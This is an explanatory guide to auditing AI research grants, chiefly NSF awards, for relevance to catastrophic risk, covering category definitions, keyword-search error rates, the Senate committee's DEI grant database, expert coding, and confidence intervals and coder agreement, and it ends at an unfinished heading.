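# How to audit AI research grants for relevance to catastrophic risk

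## What a grant audit measures

A grant audit sorts a research funder's awards into categories and measures what share of the awards, or of the dollars, falls into each. Budgets tend to name programmes and broad topics such as "artificial intelligence", so finding out how much went to a narrower purpose usually means going through the awards one by one.

The narrower purpose here is to reduce catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes or enables harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. A project is relevant to the degree that its results could change the chance or severity of such harm. Governments and foundations often announce money for "safe" or "trustworthy" AI, but few publish how much of it funds relevant projects, so outsiders have had to estimate. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency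 that funds university research, is a convenient case because anyone can search its awards.

### What the auditor can read

NSF posts the title, abstract, amount, dates, funding programme and recipient institution for each award. The abstract is a summary, often a few paragraphs long. The full proposal is seldom public.

A grant's title and abstract leave out much of the detail in its proposal. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals for NSF's AI safety programme, allowed each team 15 pages to describe its project. Every team had to include a "Safety Plan" stating the conditions under which its system would be safe and the techniques that would establish this, and NSF returned proposals that lacked this plan without reviewing them. An auditor would want the project description and Safety Plan to judge what kind of harm a project addresses. The Federation of American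 Scientists' *Trust Issues* (2023) sorted 500 NSF awards by title and abstract alone, and cautioned that it may have missed aims that appeared only in the application.

The other fields are useful, but some can mislead. Titles in the safety programme had to begin with "SLES", so the whole set is easy to find. Amounts cover several years (up to three for the programme's smaller awards and four for its larger ones), so annual totals depend on whether the auditor counts the full sum in the first year or spreads it out. NSF also lets universities submit a joint project as separate proposals, so one project can appear as two or three awards. Six of the eleven projects that NSF announced in the programme's first round involved more than one institution.

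Programme names may become a weaker clue to what an individual award funds, because the name of a broad call reveals less about each award than the name of a narrow one. In August 2026 NSF announced 12 funding opportunities worth more than $1.5 billion in total, and ExecutiveGov's *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding* describes the new calls as fewer and more concise.

### Three targets, one inside another

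"Trustworthy AI" is the broadest label an auditor might look for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines trustworthy AI systems as reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy and fair. A project that removes gender bias from a program for ranking job applicants fits this definition. Such work is worthwhile, but it has little to do with accidents or with systems that escape their operators' control.

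AI safety is the part of trustworthy AI research that aims to stop AI systems from failing dangerously or acting in ways their developers did not intend. One of the first-round SLES awards went to the University of Virginia for software that tests self-driving cars in rare but realistic scenarios to find failures before they happen on the road. Each such failure can kill people, but usually only a few.

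Catastrophic-risk relevance is even narrower. The nearest example in the same round is a Harvard project, "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", which seeks mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. Such methods could matter for much more capable systems. But NSF's two-sentence summary does not mention any large-scale harm, so a coder has to infer the connection to catastrophic risk from the words "long term" and the type of system.

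For a list of the harms themselves, an auditor can turn to the assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew on more than 100 experts to review the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The report has three categories of risk, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists with their contents:

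- malicious use, which runs from ordinary crime and manipulation to cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks
- malfunctions, which include both unreliable performance and possible loss of control
- systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market and on human autonomy

These categories separate harms by how they arise, so each contains both mild and severe cases. For example, research on AI-written scams and AI-assisted bioweapons both fall under malicious use. The obvious classes for an audit of catastrophic risk are biological and chemical attack, large-scale cyberattack and loss of control. It is debatable whether a slow erosion of human autonomy belongs with them, so auditors need to settle this in the codebook (the written rules for assigning awards to categories) before anyone starts coding.

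The nesting is only approximate. NSF's safety call excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although the international report treats deliberate attack as one of the main routes to catastrophe. Some awards are hard to classify under any rules. Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, received money from the same programme for AI that keeps power systems safe during rare events. The collapse of a large grid would be a catastrophe by most standards, but the project concerns specialised control software, which is very different from the general-purpose systems in the international report.

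A programme's label doesn't reveal which target its funder has in mind either. Schmidt Sciences, a private philanthropy, also uses the words "trustworthy AI", but its 2026 call, as posted in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, is about controlling risks from frontier AI (the most capable systems). Its first aim is to characterise and forecast misalignment, in which a system learns goals that its developers did not intend. Another strand, described in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, covers oversight of systems with superhuman capabilities. An auditor who sorted by label would group that work with the fair ranking of job applicants.

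### Four choices behind a percentage

A portfolio is all the awards a funder made in a given programme, field or period. Any published figure for the share of a portfolio that counts as "safety" depends on four decisions.

The numerator is whichever of the three targets the auditor counts. The denominator may be all the funder's awards, only its AI awards, or only the awards of a safety programme. The auditor may count awards or money, and the two give different results when a few awards are very large. Some projects are only partly relevant, such as the Federation of American Scientists' example of a new method that scores better on a benchmark and is also easier to interpret. An auditor can leave such a project out, count it in full or count it as a fraction.

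An invented portfolio of ten awards, worth $10 million in all, shows how much these decisions matter.

| Award | Project | $ million | Programme | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight of AI systems that outperform the people checking them | 0.6 | AI safety | Catastrophic risk |
| 2 | Stress tests for self-driving software | 0.8 | AI safety | AI safety |
| 3 | Safe AI control of a regional power grid | 0.8 | AI safety | AI safety; partly catastrophic risk |
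| 4 | Reading the inner workings of language models, to find faults and raise accuracy | 0.6 | General AI | AI safety; partly catastrophic risk |
| 5 | Removing gender bias from applicant ranking | 0.4 | General AI | Trustworthy AI |
| 6 | Learning from hospital records without exposing patients | 0.8 | General AI | Trustworthy AI |
| 7 | Computing cluster for AI research | 4.0 | General AI | None |
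| 8 | Machine learning applied to rainfall data | 1.0 | General AI | None |
| 9 | Faster database queries | 0.5 | Other computing | None |
| 10 | Proofs about sorting algorithms | 0.5 | Other computing | None |

Awards 1 to 6 all count as trustworthy AI, so the funder can truthfully report that 60% of its awards support it. A critic can reply, just as truthfully, that 6% of the money goes to work clearly aimed at catastrophic risk. With the numerator fixed at catastrophic-risk relevance, the other three decisions still produce this spread:

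| Denominator | Clear cases only | Partly relevant projects at half weight | Partly relevant projects in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten awards | 10% of awards, 6% of money | 20%, 13% | 30%, 20% |
| The eight AI awards | 13%, 7% | 25%, 14% | 38%, 22% |
| The three safety-programme awards | 33%, 27% | 50%, 45% | 67%, 64% |

The figures range from 6% to 67%, even though nobody disagrees about what any project is. Most of the gap between counting awards and counting money comes from the computing cluster, a single award that takes 40% of the budget. The bottom row is also flawed because it covers only the safety programme and so omits award 4, which the funder paid for from its general AI budget.

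### The size of the NSF case

The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that NSF spent around $20 million a year on dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI, or about 2.5% of the nearly $800 million a year spent on AI research and development as a whole. The estimate leaves out trustworthy-AI projects that NSF funded through ordinary programmes, which the coding of abstracts was meant to find.

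Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was one of the dedicated programmes. NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked private funders, and planned to spend $10 million a year in fiscal 2023 and 2024 on about nine awards a year. The $20 million in the call is the total for both years and matches the annual estimate for all the dedicated programmes only by coincidence. The first round awarded $10.9 million to eleven projects. NSF officials put the agency's AI activity in fiscal 2023 at over $800 million and about 500 new projects, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. On those figures, the round was about 2.2% of the new projects but less than 1.4% of the money.

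The percentage also depends on which total is used as the denominator. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the agency's fiscal 2026 budget request, puts AI funding at $635.65 million for fiscal 2024, including $342.18 million from the computing directorate. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives $965.18 million for fiscal 2025 and requests $655.23 million for fiscal 2027. A fact sheet, NSF's *Expanding the Frontiers of AI*, gives approximately $750 million a year. The same $20 million would be 2.1% of the 2025 total, 3.1% of the 2024 total and 5.8% of the computing directorate's 2024 funding for AI. Both budget documents also state in a footnote that AI funding may overlap with other topics and programmes, so adding NSF's topic totals together would count some money twice.

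As of 2026, NSF no longer takes proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES). The programme's page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists it as archived, and its last deadline passed in January 2024. The nearest current effort is AI Forge, which NSF runs with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It covers interpretability (making a system's behaviour understandable to people), resistance to deliberate attack, and AI control, which includes groundwork for keeping meaningful human control over more capable future systems. These topics are closer to catastrophic risk than most of the first SLES round was, though AI Forge's stated purpose is national security. The announcement gives no budget and leaves project funding to a forum due to start in summer 2026.

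NSF's 2027 request names "interpretability, control and robustness" in a long list of foundational topics. The previous year's list had "explainability and robustness", and NSF requested the same total for AI in both years, $655.23 million. NSF's AI table has no line for safety, so an auditor cannot tell from the change of wording whether any money moved.

An executive order of September 29, 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and NSF's AI page is now titled *Super Intelligence*. The page lists NSF's investment in the field as over $700 million a year. If the new term spreads to award abstracts, an auditor who uses the old term to define the denominator will start to miss awards.

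### Errors in sorting

All of this assumes that someone has sorted the awards correctly. Every sorting method makes mistakes, whether it uses keywords, people or language models, and four measures describe those mistakes. Suppose a funder made 1,000 awards, 50 of them relevant to catastrophic risk, and a search flags 135. The true status of each award comes from a reference set, a collection of awards that people have carefully labelled.

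| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the true share of relevant awards, 50 in 1,000 or 5%. Recall is the share of relevant awards that the search flags, 40 of 50 or 80%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant awards that it does not flag, 855 of 950 or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged awards that are relevant, only 40 of 135 or about 30%.

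Recall of 80% and specificity of 90% sound respectable, yet an auditor who reported the flagged share would announce 13.5% when the truth is 5%. The low base rate is to blame. With 19 irrelevant awards for every relevant one, a small rate of false alarms produces more flags than the relevant awards do. In symbols, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and specificity *s*:

flagged share = *rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)

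An auditor who knows *r* and *s* can solve this for the base rate:

*b* = (flagged share − (1 − *s*)) / (*r* − (1 − *s*))

In the example this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), which is 5%, the correct value. However, the result depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the auditor assumes 88%, the same search yields an estimate of 2.2%, and at 92% it yields 7.6%. An audit of a rare category therefore needs a large reference set of irrelevant awards, because a small one cannot establish specificity to within a percentage point or two.

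An audit can also get the total nearly right while misclassifying individual awards. If specificity rises to 99% and recall stays at 80%, the search flags about 50 awards, almost exactly the true number. Ten of those are irrelevant, and ten relevant awards are missing. The errors cancel out in the percentage, but a fifth of the list is wrong, which matters to anyone using it to decide which projects to renew.

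## Keyword searches of award texts

The easiest way to sort a portfolio is to search the award texts for words that relevant projects tend to use. A computer can match hundreds of terms against tens of thousands of abstracts in minutes, and anyone with the term list and matching rules can repeat the search. It is harder to find out how many of the hits are irrelevant and how many relevant awards the search missed.

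### Building and testing a search

The auditor can start by taking a few clearly relevant awards, picking out the phrases that distinguish them from ordinary AI awards, and adding synonyms and variant spellings. An audit of AI risk needs one group of terms for the technology ("machine learning", "language model") and another for the hazard ("loss of control", "misuse", "bioweapon"). An award should match at least one term from each group, which helps exclude both unrelated hazard research, such as studies of chemical spills, and machine learning research that doesn't mention a hazard.

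Small choices in the matching rules have large effects on the results. A search for "ai" finds "maintain" and "rainfall" unless the auditor restricts it to whole words. But a whole-word search for "alignment" misses "misalignment" and "aligned", so the auditor has to list those separately.

The auditor can then filter out unwanted hits by requiring two different hazard terms or excluding known phrases such as "sequence alignment", a genetics term. Most filters raise precision but lower recall.

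To estimate precision, the auditor reads a random sample of flagged awards and counts the relevant ones. Estimating recall also requires a random sample of *unflagged* awards. The auditor counts the relevant awards in that sample and scales up to estimate how many the search missed.

The second sample is much less informative for the same effort. In the earlier example of 1,000 awards, the search flagged 135, including 40 relevant ones, and missed 10 relevant awards among the other 865. Suppose the auditor reads 100 of those 865. The sample will contain one relevant award on average, but it could easily contain none or two. Estimated recall would be 100% with none, 82% with one and 70% with two, while true recall is 80%. About three times in ten, the auditor would find no relevant awards in the sample and might conclude that the search had missed none.

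A better design samples more heavily where misses are more likely. Awards that matched a single term, or that came from an AI programme without matching any hazard term, are more likely to be misses than awards for database software. The auditor can read many awards from the likelier group and few from the rest, then weight each group's results by the group's size.

Audits seldom report recall, partly because of the cost and partly because nobody complains about a miss. A lead researcher may notice and object when a search wrongly flags their project, and a journalist can check the published list, but a project that the search wrongly passed over does not appear on any list.

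### The Senate committee's search

In October 2024, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, working for Senator Ted Cruz, published the largest recent test of keyword searching on NSF awards. They were looking for grants that they said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" views of class struggle, not for AI research. They searched the descriptions of 32,198 grants for 699 words and phrases, and ended with 3,483 grants worth $2.05 billion. The committee described its steps in enough detail to examine how well the search found such grants, which is separate from the political question of whether NSF should fund them.

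Staff first counted the most common words and phrases in the grant descriptions and picked out those they associated with DEI. They added terms from two existing glossaries, along with misspellings and variants. A program then tagged every grant with the terms it contained, and a series of filters narrowed the list.

| Step | Grants removed | Grants left |
|---|---|---|
| All NSF grants in the period | – | 32,198 |
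| Drop grants with no term | 3,099 | 29,099 |
| Drop grants with only one term | 3,118 | 25,981 |
| Apply a formula that checks words in combination | 13,686 | 12,295 |
| Again drop grants with only one term | 5,715 | 6,580 |
| Drop scientific uses of ambiguous words | 3,066 | 3,514 |
| Read 1,461 grants individually | 31 | 3,483 |

The first step barely narrowed the set, because 90% of all NSF grants contained at least one term from the list, which included common words such as "status", "barrier", "historically" and "institutional". The formula narrowed it much more. For example, it kept a grant that mentioned "cultural bias" but dropped one that used "cultural" and "bias" in separate places. Staff later noticed a study of the diversity of black holes among the remaining grants, so they filtered out other words with several meanings.

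The committee published its search terms but not the formula or the list of ambiguous words, so outsiders cannot repeat the search exactly. Its account also describes no check of the 28,715 grants it dropped, so readers have no basis for estimating recall. Each filter rejected a separate group of grants, and a rough check would have meant reading only 500 abstracts, 100 from each of the five large groups.

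Committee staff read 1,461 of the flagged grants, including every grant over $1 million, and removed 31, or about 2%. The grants they read accounted for 62% of the money on the final list. Precision among these grants was therefore about 98% by the committee's own figures. That rate may not hold for the other 2,053 grants, because staff did not choose their sample at random.

### What outside readers found

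The blogger Scott Alexander downloaded the database, drew 100 grants at random and read their abstracts. In *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*, he judged 40 to fit the committee's description, 20 to be borderline and 40 not to fit. He was the only coder and acknowledged that the judgement was subjective, though he thought most cases were clear. From sampling error alone, the true share of grants that fit the description could be from about 31% to 50%.

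If 40% is right, about 1,390 grants on the list belong there, or 4.3% of all NSF grants in the period, compared with the 10.8% the committee reported. Alexander's figure of 2–3% is too low as a share of grants. The true share would be higher if the search missed relevant grants, but the number missed can't be estimated from Alexander's sample because he drew it only from the flagged list.

When unrelated grants are very common, a search can correctly exclude most of them and still produce a list with many errors. If 40% of the committee's list was wrong, the committee wrongly flagged about 1,390 of some 30,000 unrelated grants, a false-alarm rate below 5%.

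ProPublica looked for errors in a different way. Its reporters had one of the models behind ChatGPT read all the listed descriptions and explain how each might fit the committee's themes. They concentrated on the grants for which the model found no connection, then read the full summaries of those and many others. Because the reporters went looking for mistakes, their review doesn't give an error rate, but it does show how particular mistakes probably happened:

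- A $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved contained "diversify", about plant species, and "female", about a young scientist on the team.
- A project on sensors for infectious disease used "POC" to mean "point of care" and "barrier" for a part of the device.
- A device to treat severe bleeding matched "victims" and "trauma".

These projects each matched two terms, so the rule against single matches did not remove them. The same thing probably happened to a study of beetle horns in Alexander's sample. Its abstract used "diversified" and "promote diversity" about beetles, and both terms are on the committee's list. Alexander suspected that the genetic term "cis-regulatory" had caused the match, but the list does not include "cis" as a separate word.

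### One sentence of boilerplate

Alexander estimated that about 90% of the false positives came from a stock sentence about outreach attached to a project on an unrelated subject. Words with double meanings caused fewer. One grant in his sample concerned security flaws in devices that run without batteries. Its abstract ended with a promise to "promote equitable outcomes for women in computer science" through a schools programme. "Equitable" and "women" are separate terms on the committee's list, so this sentence alone was enough for the grant to pass a two-term filter.

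Such sentences are common because a 2010 law requires NSF to judge every proposal partly on its "broader impacts", meaning its benefits to society. The law names seven goals, including economic competitiveness, national defence and wider participation by women and underrepresented groups. Applicants can choose which to address, and many choose outreach. Democratic staff on the House Science Committee concluded in an April 2025 rebuttal that most of the flagged grants were on the list for their broader-impacts text, not their core research. The rebuttal is partisan, but its finding agrees with Alexander's sample.

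Some of the boilerplate came from NSF itself. ProPublica traced the flag on one project, which aimed to reduce floods in Houston, to NSF's standard description of the programme that funded it. The description contained "socioeconomic" and "equal opportunity", and the same text appeared in more than two dozen other grants on the list. The Democratic staff also found that 14% of the award descriptions were duplicates. One repeated paragraph can wrongly flag every grant that contains it.

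Boilerplate also partly explains why the committee's staff rejected 2% of the grants they read while Alexander rejected 40%. The committee's "Status" category covered grants that described people as members of an underrepresented or disadvantaged group, a definition that a single outreach sentence can meet. Alexander was asking what the project was mainly about. Because the staff and Alexander measured precision against different criteria, auditors who report precision also have to state what they counted as a correct hit.

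The rebuttal recommended recording each award's primary and secondary goals, and marking which activities respond to legal requirements. A keyword search can do a crude version of this by noting where a term appears. A match in the title or the technical paragraphs is better evidence than one in the closing sentences. Deleting the broader-impacts text could make an AI audit miss technical projects that mention large-scale harm only there.

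### From a list to terminations

The database became public in February 2025. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*, Cruz had asked for "significant scrutiny" of the awards in it. By then, NSF was reviewing its grants against President Trump's executive orders on DEI. The House Science Committee Democrats reported that NSF's keywords had flagged about 10,000 grants for staff to examine, and that every keyword matched a term on Cruz's list.

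In a lawsuit brought by University of California researchers, NSF later confirmed that it had built its keyword list from the Cruz report, according to Higher Ed Dive. NSF told the court it had used the list and an internal search tool to choose grants for cancellation "using general criteria" instead of assessing each one. Cancellations by several federal agencies affected more than a thousand grants at the university, worth nearly $2 billion, according to Local News Matters (2026). The researchers have asked the judge to rule the terminations unconstitutional, and a hearing is set for October 20, 2026.

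It is unclear what share of all NSF cancellations the keywords account for. The agency had ended 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion by May 21, 2025, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025). The Hechinger Report found that many of the cancelled projects, but not all, were in the Cruz database.

NSF also did not tell the court which term led to which cancellation, as Higher Ed Dive noted in comparing the agencies' lists. The US National Institutes of Health did so in some cases. Errors are hard to trace without that record. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder, who lost a grant for research on AI literacy, had received no official explanation but told Miller and Zimmer (*National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, 2025) that she suspected the word "misinformation" in the abstract was the cause. An audit should store the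 matched term and the sentence around it with every flagged award.

Auditors can correct an estimated total by reading a random sample of the hits, even when only 40% of the hits are relevant. But they can't use the sample to justify cancelling any particular unread grant, because they don't know which of those grants were matched by mistake.

### Searching for AI risk

A keyword search for grants relevant to AI risk would return the same two kinds of false positive. "Safety" appears in abstracts about hospitals, food and road traffic. "Robust" describes statistical methods and supply chains, and is also a general word of praise. "Alignment" can mean matching DNA sequences, pairing images with captions or fitting a school curriculum to a standard. Also requiring an AI term would remove some of these, but not the grants for pairing images with captions, because that is AI research too.

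Boilerplate would probably cause more false matches here too. Any researcher whose project improves a model's accuracy can truthfully promise more reliable and trustworthy AI in the last paragraph of the award text. One grant in Alexander's sample, for a centre that develops technology to treat brain disorders, listed "ethical artificial intelligence" among the centre's many fields of expertise. A search for trustworthy AI would flag the whole centre because of that phrase. The Democratic rebuttal is open to a similar objection. It counts $217 million of flagged awards that contain the term "artificial intelligence", but an award can contain the term without funding AI research.

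Missed awards are a more serious problem for AI risk than for DEI, because the law encouraged applicants to use DEI vocabulary. A researcher working on detecting unfamiliar inputs, or proving that a neural network stays within set limits, may describe the mathematics and never mention danger. A project on screening orders for synthetic DNA could reduce the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons without using the word "AI". A list of hazard terms would miss such projects unless the auditor added each field's technical vocabulary, which would also bring in many irrelevant awards.

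The meaning of a term can also change within a few years. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which of its answers are better. Safety researchers helped develop it to make systems do what people want, and in 2021 the term was a fair sign of safety work. Companies then adopted the technique as a standard step in building chatbots. On arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers, a search for RLHF and closely related methods finds 25 papers from 2021, 275 from 2023 and 1,777 from 2025, a 71-fold rise. Over the same period, a combined search for safety-specific phrases, counting each paper once, rose about elevenfold, from 351 papers to 3,813. An auditor who kept RLHF on the list of safety terms would report rapid growth in safety research that was largely due to work on chatbots.

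Other terms were too broad from the start. In the same set of arXiv searches, removing the bare word "interpretability" and keeping only more specific phrases cut the count for that topic severalfold. Official vocabulary also changes. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If grant abstracts make the same change, a search for "safety" will show a decline even where the work continues. Applicants who know which words a funder favours or punishes may also reword their abstracts to suit.

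Trends in keyword counts are especially doubtful. The Senate committee reported that DEI grants rose from 0.29% of grants starting in 2021 to 27% of those starting in 2024. A ninetyfold increase in three years is unlikely to reflect only a change in research, and the committee's account of its method doesn't mention checking whether award descriptions had become longer or changed in style. An auditor of AI grants can guard against misleading trends by measuring precision and recall separately for each year. If the term list changes, the auditor can run the old and new versions on the same year's awards to see how much of any jump comes from the new terms.

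Keyword searches work best as a broad first pass, with people or a more careful classifier checking the results. The Federation of American Scientists began its study of NSF awards with such a search. At that stage, the auditor can accept low precision in exchange for high recall. In the example of 1,000 awards, suppose a looser search flags 300 and catches 48 of the 50 relevant ones. Its precision is only 16%, but the auditor has 700 fewer abstracts to read and misses only two relevant awards. Alexander needed an hour to read 100 abstracts, so reading all 300 would take about three hours.

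## Expert coding of award abstracts

In expert coding, people who know the field read each award abstract and assign the award to a category. Unlike a keyword search, a reader can usually distinguish what a project studies from what the abstract's last paragraph promises. Reading is slow, so auditors usually code a sample and extrapolate to the full set of awards, which introduces sampling error. Readers also disagree about how to categorize awards, and a larger sample doesn't fix that.

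### The Federation of American Scientists study

The Federation of American Scientists coded awards from NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research, for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Its analysts searched NSF's award database for nine terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "natural language processing", "reinforcement learning", the abbreviations of all four, and "computer vision". The search returned about 1,000 awards for each year, roughly 5,000 in all. The analysts put recall ahead of precision, so many of these awards had little to do with AI. They believed they had found nearly all the AI awards but described no check of the awards the search excluded. An abstract that mentioned only "deep learning" or "neural networks" would not have matched.

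The analysts gave every result a random number and took the 100 lowest for each year. They read the titles and abstracts of these 500 awards and assigned each a primary research direction from seven categories. Where a project seemed to have several aims, they added a secondary and sometimes a tertiary direction.

| Category | What it covered | Share of AI money, by primary direction |
|---|---|---|
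| Robustness and safety | Keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions or against hostile inputs | About 6% |
| Interpretability | Understanding how a system reaches its decisions | About 2% |
| Fairness | Reducing harmful bias in a system's behaviour | About 2% |
| Privacy | Training systems without exposing personal data | Rose from under 1% to at least 5% |
| Capabilities | Better performance, and general resources such as computing clusters | 85–90% together with applications |
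| Applications | Existing AI methods used in other fields | (see capabilities) |
| Other | Awards that were not about AI | Left out of the total |

The four trustworthy-AI categories together received about 10–15% of the AI money in most years, with no clear trend. Counting every project with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI raised the figure to about 18% over the five years.

Many abstracts described plans to recruit researchers from underrepresented groups. The human analysts did not count this as fairness research, because the category was about how AI systems behave. They thus avoided the mistake that filled the Cruz database with false positives.

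In its summary, the federation reports that privacy's share of funding rose from 0.1% to about 5%, but in the body it reports a rise from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. Only the starting figures are compatible. The analysts could not explain the rise, which began around fiscal 2020. Because the total was flat, a gain of five points or more for privacy should have meant a similar combined loss for the other three categories, yet the federation reported no clear trend in any of them. Small yearly samples could easily produce this pattern.

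None of the seven categories is specific to catastrophic risk. The definition of robustness mentions "catastrophic failure", but the phrase refers to a model breaking down on data unlike its training data, and the category's example is a vision system that learns misleading patterns. Coders might have put research on overseeing AI systems that outperform their overseers under robustness, interpretability or capabilities, depending on how the abstract described it. They might have put a project on screening DNA orders under applications or "other". The 6% for robustness is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share relevant to catastrophic risk.

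### Sampling error

The federation's report doesn't state how many of each year's 100 abstracts were about AI, and it gives no margins of error. Suppose 60 were about AI and four of those concerned robustness, a share of 6.7%. Another random sample from the same year might have contained two such awards or eight.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, produces a range containing the true share about 95% of the time. For small counts a good choice is the Wilson interval. With *p* as the share found in the sample, *n* as the number of awards and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

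(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For four awards out of 60, this gives about 3% to 16%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.4% to 13%, and with only one award out of 60 its lower end falls below zero.

The next table applies the Wilson formula to counts that roughly match the federation's results, first for one year and then for all five years combined.

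| Category | One year (60 AI awards) | 95% interval | Five years (300 AI awards) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, or fairness | 1 | 0.3–9% | 5 | 0.7–4% |
| Robustness | 4 | 3–16% | 20 | 4–10% |
| All trustworthy AI | 7 | 6–22% | 35 | 9–16% |

The five-year averages are reasonably informative, but the yearly figures are not. If the true share of trustworthy AI had doubled from 10% to 20% between two years, comparing two yearly samples of 60 AI awards would detect the change only about a third of the time. The yearly figures stayed at 10–15%, but this is weak evidence of steady funding, because chance alone would typically spread five yearly results over about ten percentage points.

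The same caution applies to privacy. Suppose the analysts found one privacy award in the 2018 sample and four in the 2022 sample. If the true share had not changed, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would appear about a quarter of the time. The evidence for a real increase is somewhat stronger than this two-year comparison suggests, because the rise appears in several years' samples.

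The precision of these estimates depends mostly on how many awards the coders read, and very little on what share of the search results that is. The federation chose 100 abstracts a year partly because they made up about a tenth of the results, but reading a tenth narrows the intervals above by only about 5%. The federation also did not expect the proportions to shift much if it read two or three times as many abstracts. To estimate robustness to within two percentage points either way, coders would need to read about 500 of a year's 1,000 results.

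The share of awards relevant to catastrophic risk is even harder to estimate, because such awards are probably rarer. If 1% of AI awards were relevant, the 300 or so AI awards in the five-year sample would include about three. The interval would then run from 0.3% to 3%, even if the coders made no mistakes.

### Why shares of money are less certain

These intervals are for shares of awards, but the federation published shares of money, which a few very large awards can dominate. EnterpriseTech's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* (2018) reports that funding in a 2018 NSF security programme started with awards of up to $500,000. George Washington University's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023) reports that an institute for trustworthy AI, which NSF announced in May 2023, after the period of the federation's study, received $20 million.

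In a hypothetical sample of 60 AI awards of $500,000 each, six are for trustworthy AI, so their share is 10% whether the auditor counts awards or money. Adding one $20 million institute raises the share of money to 46% if the institute works on trustworthy AI, or lowers it to 6% if it works on capabilities. The share of awards stays at roughly 10% to 12% in both cases.

Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size, which is the square of the total amount divided by the sum of the squared amounts. Here it is 50² / (60 × 0.5² + 20²), or about six. For estimating the share of money, the 61 awards provide about as much information as six awards of equal size.

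Auditors can avoid most of the problem by reading every award above some amount, say $2 million, and sampling only the smaller ones. The large awards then contribute no sampling error. The federation drew its sample without regard to award size.

### When coders disagree

The federation warned that its results relied heavily on individual judgement. It did not report how often its coders agreed or how many people read each abstract. The analysts hoped that specific categories would produce more agreement than a simple choice between "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy", but they did not publish a test of this. They did publish the list of sampled awards with the category given to each, so another team could recode the list and measure agreement.

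The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project linked to Georgetown University that tracks research publications, did similar coding on journal articles and conference papers. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its staff read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not, mainly to train a classifier. Other researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles, and the two sets of labels matched for 75% of them. ETO defined safety broadly, including work on unwanted bias and explainability.

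Much of the 75% agreement would occur by chance. If most articles are irrelevant, two people who marked articles at random would often both say "no". ETO's documentation does not include the share of articles that each coder marked as relevant, so the example below assumes 30% for both. The published accuracy figures for ETO's classifier imply a similar share, 31%, for the articles used to test it. The table scales the result to 200 articles.

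| | Coder B: relevant | Coder B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: relevant | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Coder A: not relevant | 25 | 115 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The coders agree on 150 articles, or 75%. If each had picked 60 articles at random, they would have agreed on about 116, or 58%: 18 that both marked relevant and 98 that both marked irrelevant. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

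κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Common rules of thumb place 0.4 on the border between "fair" and "moderate" agreement. Coder B confirmed only 35 of the 60 articles that coder A marked relevant.

Kappa depends heavily on the assumed 30%. With the same 75% agreement, it would be 0.5 if both coders had marked half the articles relevant and only 0.02 if both had marked 15%. The agreement rate also has sampling error, and with 256 articles the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 80%.

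Neither percentage agreement nor kappa shows whether one coder is stricter than the other. In the table the disagreements are balanced, so both coders mark 30% of articles as about safety and differ only over which ones. But agreement would also be 75% if one coder marked 17.5% of the articles and the other marked those same articles plus another 25%, for a total of 42.5%. An audit by the strict coder would then report less than half the share that the lenient coder found. Auditors should publish each coder's total, or the whole table, along with kappa.

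Percentage agreement is close to useless for a rare category, because coders agree on most awards by chance. If two coders read 1,000 awards and each marks 50 at random as relevant to catastrophic risk, they will agree on about 90.5% of the awards. If they instead agree on 95%, they have still marked only 25 of the same awards, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.5. Coders' false positives also inflate the count of a rare category, as false positives from a search do.

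### The nanotechnology audits

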